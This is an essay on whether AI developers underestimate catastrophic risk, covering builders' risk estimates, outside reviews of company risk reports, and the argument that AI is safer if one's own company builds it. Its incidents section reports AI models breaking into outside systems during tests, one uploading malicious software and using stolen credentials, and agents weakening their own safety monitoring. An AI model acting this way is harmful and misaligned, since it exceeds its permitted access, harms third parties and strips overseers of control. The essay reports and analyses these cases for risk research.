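Critch argued in 2018 that an illusion of control could keep AI developers from noticing that they had built an unstoppable system, and that unrealistic optimism could make them trust it too readily. He also warned that software teams tend to stick with failing designs and that people grow fond of things they see often, so a team that had worked with a model for months might come to feel it was safe. The system might also deceive its developers, and more testing could then falsely reassure them.

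For the full argument to work, five things have to be true:

- Developers have to rely on judgment because no established method can measure the risk. Anthropic more or less accepts this, and calls the work of making its models behave safely "unsettled science".
- People in this position overrate their control. Laboratory experiments support this for people who act often, usually succeed and have little real influence, but people with a lot of influence tend to underrate it.
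- Expertise doesn't correct the error. Surgeons' estimates of their complication rates support this, but NASA's working engineers judged the shuttle's risk far better than their managers did.
- Developers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are lower than the evidence justifies.
- Low estimates lead developers to take fewer precautions. Most of the evidence for this in other fields is correlational.

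Research on surgeons and drivers can't show whether AI developers' estimates of catastrophe are too low. That requires evidence about the developers themselves.

### What builders say the chances are

Some AI builders give high estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which is not what we would expect if they had the blind spot Critch described. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports his personal estimate of the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure for a vaguer outcome at an Axios event in September 2025.

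The table compares their answers with those of other groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The last two rows come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which included people with excellent records of predicting world events.

| Who | Outcome | Answer |
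|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI researchers | Catastrophe | About 40% of them said above 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Skilled forecasters in the tournament | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Hubinger's estimate is at least 26 times the skilled forecasters', although it covers a much shorter period. The forecasters answered before ChatGPT's release and might answer differently now. They may also have been wrong, so a builder who gives a higher estimate could still be too optimistic.

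Two people also can't represent a whole industry. Someone who works on alignment probably chose the job because the risk worried them. According to Field, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 1%. The general public may be gloomier than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But that question covered all of AI's possible effects, including those on jobs.

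Leaders' public answers can also change with the occasion. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei replied that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may have become more optimistic since giving the 25% figure, or he may not consider 25% high. Nate Soares, the AI safety researcher who writes as So8res, thinks Amodei was avoiding the question.

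We also can't infer a builder's view of current systems from a high risk estimate for the coming decade. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, since a risk of 0.1% in the first year that grew by half every year would add up to about 11% over ten years. A builder could be right to worry about the decade and still underestimate the danger of this year's model.

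### Company ratings and outside reviews

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk from its own models, and METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of programmers' speed, has reviewed several of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that it thought Claude Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, although it considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

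By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so high on most tests of autonomy that the tests revealed little. METR found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether its models could automate AI research. Critch had expected this reliance on intuition, though intuition can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the staff overrated how much AI helped them, as the developers in METR's speed trial did, they would overstate the risk of automated research.

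Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models from February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also raised an earlier risk rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters. Its report lists several ways it could be wrong about misalignment. For example, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, or might recognize more often that they were being tested.

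Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had estimated, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They accepted Anthropic's estimate but thought the evidence did not justify much confidence in it, which suggests overprecision more than optimism.

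A company could correctly estimate the risk of its current AI model and still have an illusion of control if it overestimates how much its safeguards reduce that risk. This matters because the model's limited abilities also reduce the risk, and those limits may not last. Suppose a company and its reviewers agree that a highly capable model with no safeguards would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that today's model has a 0.1% chance. The company thinks the model's limited abilities and its safeguards each cut the risk to a tenth. The reviewers think the limited abilities cut it to a fiftieth and the safeguards only cut it in half. If the next model has the same safeguards but not the same limits, the company will expect a risk of 1% and the reviewers will expect 5%.

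METR disagreed more directly with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concludes that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

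Outsiders can't easily check who was right about July. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The reviewers may also be biased. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing. On the other hand, people who choose to work for an organization that looks for dangerous AI abilities may be more inclined to find them.

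### Incidents that testing did not predict

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organizations. The models had been doing hacking exercises that required finding a piece of secret text on another machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company found these incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth that the search had missed.

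Anthropic was most worried by the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic had not seen anything this serious in its tests before release. It had seen milder versions of the same behavior, such as a model searching for users' credentials, and had described them in its public documentation. But it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the network was real. Similarly, Rasmussen's team in the 1970s knew many of the things that could go wrong in a reactor but missed some of the ways they could combine.

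The incidents also show how a long record of safe runs can mislead a developer. The first three Anthropic found involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when the company recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behavior was rare in the records because the conditions were rare, so thousands more ordinary tests would have revealed little about it.

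The configuration error is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorized actions.

OpenAI had similar surprises. Axios reports that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying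 explanation, so it probably did not predict these failures.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk as low. It is also hard to judge whether a company underestimated a risk without knowing its forecast. If a company had privately given such a break-in a 20% chance, one break-in would not show that it was too optimistic.

The direction of later corrections is more informative. If a company's judgments are unbiased, it should learn that things were better than it thought about as often as it learns they were worse. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later decided that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The gap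 in the filters and METR's finding about acceleration were also bad news. If good and bad news were equally likely, three corrections would all be bad one time in eight. This is weak evidence of optimism, made weaker because people investigate incidents more often than uneventful months. The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't count as a correction because the newer rating covers more capable models.

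### What developers write down and what worries them

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected about 460,000 Hugging Face model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The study sorted the 37,401 risks that developers did mention and compared them with 869 incidents in a database of news reports.

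| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote a lot about faults in the model itself and little about what other people might do with it. They could be watching their own work closely and overlooking misuse. But a risk's share of mentions is not an estimate of its probability. Developers may assume that everyone knows about fraud, and journalists may prefer stories about fraud to stories about software errors. Many developers also copied their risk sections from other model cards, so the figures partly reflect what a few popular cards contained. Most people who post models on Hugging Face don't build frontier AI.

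In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which are systems that use other software to act on their own. The developers ranked the risks of their products and explained what they had done about one of those risks.

These developers were often frank about how little control they had. One said the rules for an agent could be broken, so the constraints "are not really constraints". Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because these were themselves AI systems. Some ranked a risk higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had an illusion of control.

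Others were more confident. Fourteen based their rankings partly on how robust they thought their system was, and one ranked a type of error low because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". The developers also gave little attention to harms such as job losses, which did not threaten the product. Twenty-two said that safeguards increased engineering costs, and 15 described risks that came from other teams' work or that they considered someone else's responsibility.

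The study can't show how common these attitudes are. All the participants worked for one company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so they were probably more aware of such risks than most developers.

The 111 participants in Field's survey, mostly academics, said whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also said how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term well agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

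That gap could mean that people feel in control until they learn why an off switch might fail. However, the percentages represent about four of 26 people and 35 of 85. Some of the 26 were safety researchers, who overwhelmingly rejected the statement. If about eight of the 26 were safety researchers who disagreed, leaving them out would raise the figure for the rest to about 22%, which is not statistically significantly different from 41%. People who already doubt the off switch may also be more likely to read about oversight.

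The results also don't show that builders feel more in control than other experts. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry professionals averaged 2.71 for agreement with the statement about turning AI off, slightly below academics' 2.93. Industry professionals agreed somewhat more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27), but Field's figures imply that only about 14 industry professionals took part.

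### Why builders might exaggerate

Some AI builders publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which counts against Critch's argument. Even if such statements aren't typical of the industry, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that its leading figures can't imagine a catastrophe.

AI companies' warnings about their own systems may also serve as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The restriction also signalled to potential customers that the model was very powerful. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical improvement in finding them. Anthropic's concern therefore had a basis, though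 some of the talk about the model may have gone beyond the evidence.

Analysts were also suspicious when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased the company as boasting that it was "much better than OpenAI" because it had three hacks to report. But Anthropic also admitted that its tests had failed to predict the incidents and that its first explanation was wrong, which would make its models harder to sell to customers such as banks.

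A company can also exaggerate its model's power while underestimating its danger. It benefits most if customers believe the model is extremely capable and the company has it under control. If both claims are exaggerated, the company will sound alarmed about AI and still take too few precautions with its own system. Evidence that companies exaggerate their models' abilities therefore doesn't refute Critch's concern, which was about control.

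A stronger objection is that, without a base rate for catastrophe, nobody knows the correct estimate of the risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to analyze arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

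A builder who expects to have time to fix mistakes will give a low estimate of the risk without an illusion of control or wishful thinking, and she may be right. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that pessimists are biased. The lack of a base rate is a reason not to accuse builders of bias on this question, but not a reason to think their estimates are accurate.

### Underestimating a risk or accepting it

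Someone who builds a dangerous system may know how dangerous it is. Suppose two chief executives each release a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks the chance is 0.5% and would cancel the release if she knew the truth. The other correctly thinks it is 5% and goes ahead because she expects large benefits, or because she thinks a competitor would do something worse. Better information would change only the first executive's decision.

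So8res accuses AI leaders of regularly acknowledging a sizable chance of destroying humanity and continuing anyway. If that is accurate, psychological bias is not the main problem, and teaching leaders about it would accomplish little. Laws, liability or public pressure would be more likely to affect what they do.

The IBM interviews suggest that ordinary developers can also accept risks knowingly. Many could describe a danger in detail but still postponed work on it because of a deadline or the cost. One developer called the disclaimer he had added to his product "a crappy solution", so he evidently did not think it had made the product safe.

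The two explanations can also both apply to the same person. A leader may accept a 10% risk because she believes her safeguards have reduced it from 30%. If the safeguards do nothing, she is still knowingly taking a risk, but it is three times as large as she thinks.

### Forecasts that could settle the question

To find out whether builders underestimate risks, researchers would need forecasts of events that happen often enough to count. Before releasing a model, a company could state the probability that the model will gain unauthorized access to an outside system within six months, that outside testers will defeat a particular safeguard within 30 days, or that the company will have to raise a published risk rating. Researchers can't check a forecast of "low" risk against outcomes, because it doesn't specify how often the event should happen.

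Suppose AI companies made 60 such forecasts and gave each event a 5% chance. If the companies were well calibrated and the events were independent, about three of the events would happen, and the chance of nine or more would be about 0.3%. Nine would then be strong evidence of optimism. But similar models tend to fail in similar ways, so researchers would need more forecasts, preferably from several companies and generations of models.

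Outside experts with the same information should forecast the same events as the builders. If both groups were equally wrong, the events were probably hard to predict, but if only the builders were too optimistic, their position would be a more likely cause. Staff who don't work on safety should also take part, and all staff should answer anonymously, so that the forecasts don't come only from the most worried people or from those who speak for the company.

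Regular outside reviews could supply the results. METR (2026), which has assessed the risk from agents that AI companies use internally, considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than reviews of one model at its public release. Periodic reviews could also catch failures that happen during testing, as the break-ins did.

Builders who forecast minor AI incidents well might still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe. But the eroded seals on NASA's space shuttle were a better guide to its danger than its record of successful flights. If builders kept underestimating similar problems in AI systems, there would be little reason to trust their estimates of more serious risks.

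The companies would also have to state in advance what level of risk would make them stop. If a company continued after its own estimate passed that level, it would be knowingly accepting the risk.

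## The belief that AI is safer if one's own organization builds it

Executives who knowingly accept a large risk usually justify it by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same system. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

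This reasoning combines the claim that the organization would be more careful than whoever would otherwise build AI with the claim that its taking part lowers the total risk. A company could be more careful than the alternative without lowering the total risk.

### How the argument spread from OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI email archives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the email, which became public through a lawsuit between the two men. A month later Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation should own the technology. He also wanted researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built, which he thought would remove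 some of the conflict of interest.

OpenAI (2024) published more of these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders.

Musk particularly feared Google's AI company, DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. In 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The founders soon had similar fears about each other. When Musk demanded control of a new for-profit company in 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that they shared his worry that Hassabis could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship. They said that, for the same reason, they did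 not want a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Several people who had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model founded Anthropic, and Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller version of Altman's argument. The company said that safety researchers needed an organization that could build large models, because the most serious dangers might appear only in AI systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that building such models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off "a balancing act".

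Anthropic still makes this argument. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's constitution for its Claude models, which describes building AI as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In October 2026, it also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

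Musk has more recently made this argument without claiming to be more careful. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI, then realized that it would happen with or without him. He said he could be "a spectator or a participant", and preferred to participate.

### Whether each company can be the careful one

In *Bengio* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that will use advanced AI morally. At most one of them can be right. Some companies could still be safer than others, and one may well be the safest. But as with the hundred engineers who each rated their own system safer than the rest, the claims alone don't show who is wrong.

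Outside ratings help somewhat in comparing companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American AI safety organization, asks a panel of academics and governance experts to grade these practices. The table shows five companies' scores in two editions of this assessment.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
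| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The later ones appear in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

Anthropic came first both times, so its belief that it is more careful than its rivals has some independent support. But OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment in July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Overall, OpenAI led Google DeepMind, the rival its founders feared, by only about a quarter of a point. A founder's worries about safety evidently don't guarantee a careful company. Musk has said that he helped start OpenAI because Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take safety seriously enough, but his own company now has a failing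 grade, far below Google DeepMind's.

The grades measure practices rather than the chance of a catastrophe. Reviewers rely on public documents and a company survey, which five of the eight companies returned in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A company that discloses more can therefore score better without being safer. A company with poor practices and weak models might also be less dangerous than a careful company with the strongest models. The institute is also not neutral about the industry. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", though that view would more easily explain low grades for everyone than how the companies rank.

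A company can also be the safest of a group without being safe. In 2025 every company received a D or an F for existential safety, which includes planning for how to control AI more capable than people. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how, for over two decades, anesthetists tolerated a death rate more than a hundred times today's. The rate was low by the standards of health care, so few of them seem to have asked whether it could be much lower.

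Builders may also expect too much of their own safety work. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model, and the problem remained unsolved long afterward. This is only one forecast, and easy to pick out in hindsight, but it concerned OpenAI's own work.

### When joining lowers the total risk

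A simple inequality shows why being more careful isn't enough. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Assume that a rival will certainly build a dangerous system if we stay out, and that its system has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe. If we join, there is a chance *q* that we build the system in the rival's place, with a lower risk *s*. But one more competitor makes everybody hurry, which adds *d* to the total risk. The risk is *r* without us and *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *d* with us, so joining helps only if:

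*q*(*r* − *s*) > *d*

With *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, the left side is 0.03. Our joining lowers the risk from 20% to 17% if it doesn't speed up the race. But if the faster race adds more than three percentage points of risk, our joining makes the world more dangerous, even though we are twice as safe as the rival.

The table shows how the gain changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain in percentage points, before subtracting *d* |
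|---|---|
| As above | 3 |
| Our risk is 15% instead of 10% | 1.5 |
| Our chance of taking the rival's place is 10% instead of 30% | 1 |
| The rival has only a 50% chance of building the system if we stay out | 0 |
| The rival adopts our safety methods, which cut its risk to 18% | 4.4 |

The second row halves the company's safety advantage. A company that believes it has the full advantage will join the race even if it expects the added competition to raise the risk by two percentage points, because it thinks the total risk will fall from 20% to 19%. If its true advantage is half as large, the risk will rise to 20.5%.

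Comparative optimism, the belief that one's own company is safer relative to a rival than it really is, leads people to overestimate how much they would reduce risk by joining that company. Overestimating the rival's risk inflates this estimate as much as underestimating one's own company's risk by the same amount. General optimism about AI doesn't have this effect, since someone who underestimates both companies' risks by half will also underestimate the gain from joining by half.

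Overestimating *q* is closer to an illusion of control, because it exaggerates an organization's influence over who builds the system. If five companies each believe they have a 30% chance of building the system first, their estimates add up to 150%, so at least one of them must be too high.

The fourth row tests Altman's premise that AI was coming anyway. It assumes a 30% chance that we build the system, whether or not the rival would have. In some of those cases we create a danger that would not otherwise have existed, and with these numbers the added risk cancels the whole benefit of being safer.

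Nobody has measured *d*, but the companies' histories suggest that it isn't zero. Sutskever's 2017 plan for "the business of building safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) began with having the best results each year. He also wanted to increase OpenAI's AI chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". After realizing that it would need billions of dollars, OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019.

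Anthropic was more cautious at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that the company later released models it described as doing so.

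*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Companies such as Anthropic may have had little effect on the pace of AI development if Google and others would have moved as fast without them, but there is no way to test this.

### The case for taking part

The best argument for joining, given in the last row of the table, is that a company whose safety methods spread to its rivals can reduce the total risk even if it never builds the most dangerous system itself. Anthropic argued in 2023 that it could develop such methods only by working with the largest models. It also said that if safe AI turned out to be almost impossible, its role would be to prove this and "sound the alarm".

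The argument depends on rival laboratories using the company's safety research. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak complains that the company did not explain why they would. He also points out that it didn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up.

Builders can also influence governments. Altman and Amodei both addressed the United Nations Security Council in the autumn of 2026, and Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, found their speeches very similar to his own. A warning may be more convincing when it comes from people who would lose money if governments acted on it. But a company can use its influence to weaken a law. Lansing notes that Anthropic publicly opposed the California safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one, SB 53.

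Cautious researchers have another reason to stay: their employer might replace them with less cautious ones. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and they presumably got more attention than 1,300 outsiders would have. Bengio concedes that there are good reasons to stay, above all access to the companies' information and resources.

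### Why some researchers want their colleagues to leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were.

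Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure would eventually have to "cut corners". If he is right, the race that adds *d* to everyone's risk also reduces *s*, the advantage that was the reason for joining, even at a careful company.

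Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares suggests that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger did not resign, so two people who took the risk seriously reached opposite conclusions about whether to stay.

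In October, Bengio called on employees who prioritize safety to leave frontier companies. He rejects the argument that a company must win to keep the technology from China or a less moral American rival, because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build it safely. In terms of the inequality, he thinks *s* is unacceptably high for everyone, whatever the differences between companies.

Bengio also said that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time.

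Bengio's appeal deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' claims. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and invited people who leave those companies to help organizations like it. He wrote that he had "never been more confident" of reaching AI that people can control. So he too believes that AI will be safer if people like him build it. LawZero may add less to the race because it has no shareholders, but outsiders should still check whether its methods work.

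Yudkowsky and Soares think company leaders keep building AI partly because of money, status and ordinary overoptimism about an untested plan. They also think leaders have grown used to risks that other engineers would never accept. By their account, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while Amodei has calmly put the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10% to 25%. They also suspect that some leaders don't fully believe their own warnings.

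Yudkowsky and Soares's most useful point is about selection. Some people in 2015 already thought that controlling superintelligence would be extremely hard, and none of them founded OpenAI. The people who run AI companies are the ones who convinced themselves that building it would be all right, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. However, Yudkowsky and Soares present much of their psychological explanation as guesswork, and people selected for their optimism can still be correct.

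### Telling a sound argument from a convenient one

A sincere strategist and a self-serving one would both say that their company has to stay in the race. The sincere one has compared the risks, while the self-serving one wants to build AI and uses the comparison to justify it. She may still believe what she says, because she knows her own company's precautions in detail and hears about rivals mainly when something goes wrong. Coxon said that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

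Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers now often say China would otherwise build AI first, but that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began. Musk did raise China in July 2017, more than a year after the company started. The argument may still be correct, but it came too late to have caused the decision to start OpenAI.

Promises to stop are better evidence, because a company makes them before it knows what it will have to give up to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*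 (2026).

Breaking such a promise doesn't prove bias. If a less careful rival would take over, the inequality can favor continuing even when one's own system is very dangerous. But the companies already had rivals when they made the promises, so a careful strategist would have planned for competition. She could have promised to pause if two named competitors did the same, or said in advance what evidence would convince her that her safety advantage was gone.

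Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A sound strategist could take that position, and so could someone who expects the condition will never be met. One way to distinguish them is to look at how much the company gives up to bring about a joint slowdown, for example by supporting binding rules that would end its lead.

Outside review is another test, if the company can't veto the result. Anthropic had a veto over one of METR's reviews in 2026, though the company removed nothing. But a review of one company's models addresses only *s*. The case for joining also depends on *r*, so reviewers would need to examine several companies by the same standard.

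Researchers could also test employees' judgment by asking them to rank several companies' safety plans, including their own company's, with and without the company names. If employees put their own company's plan first only when they can see the names, their preference comes from loyalty rather than the plan's content.
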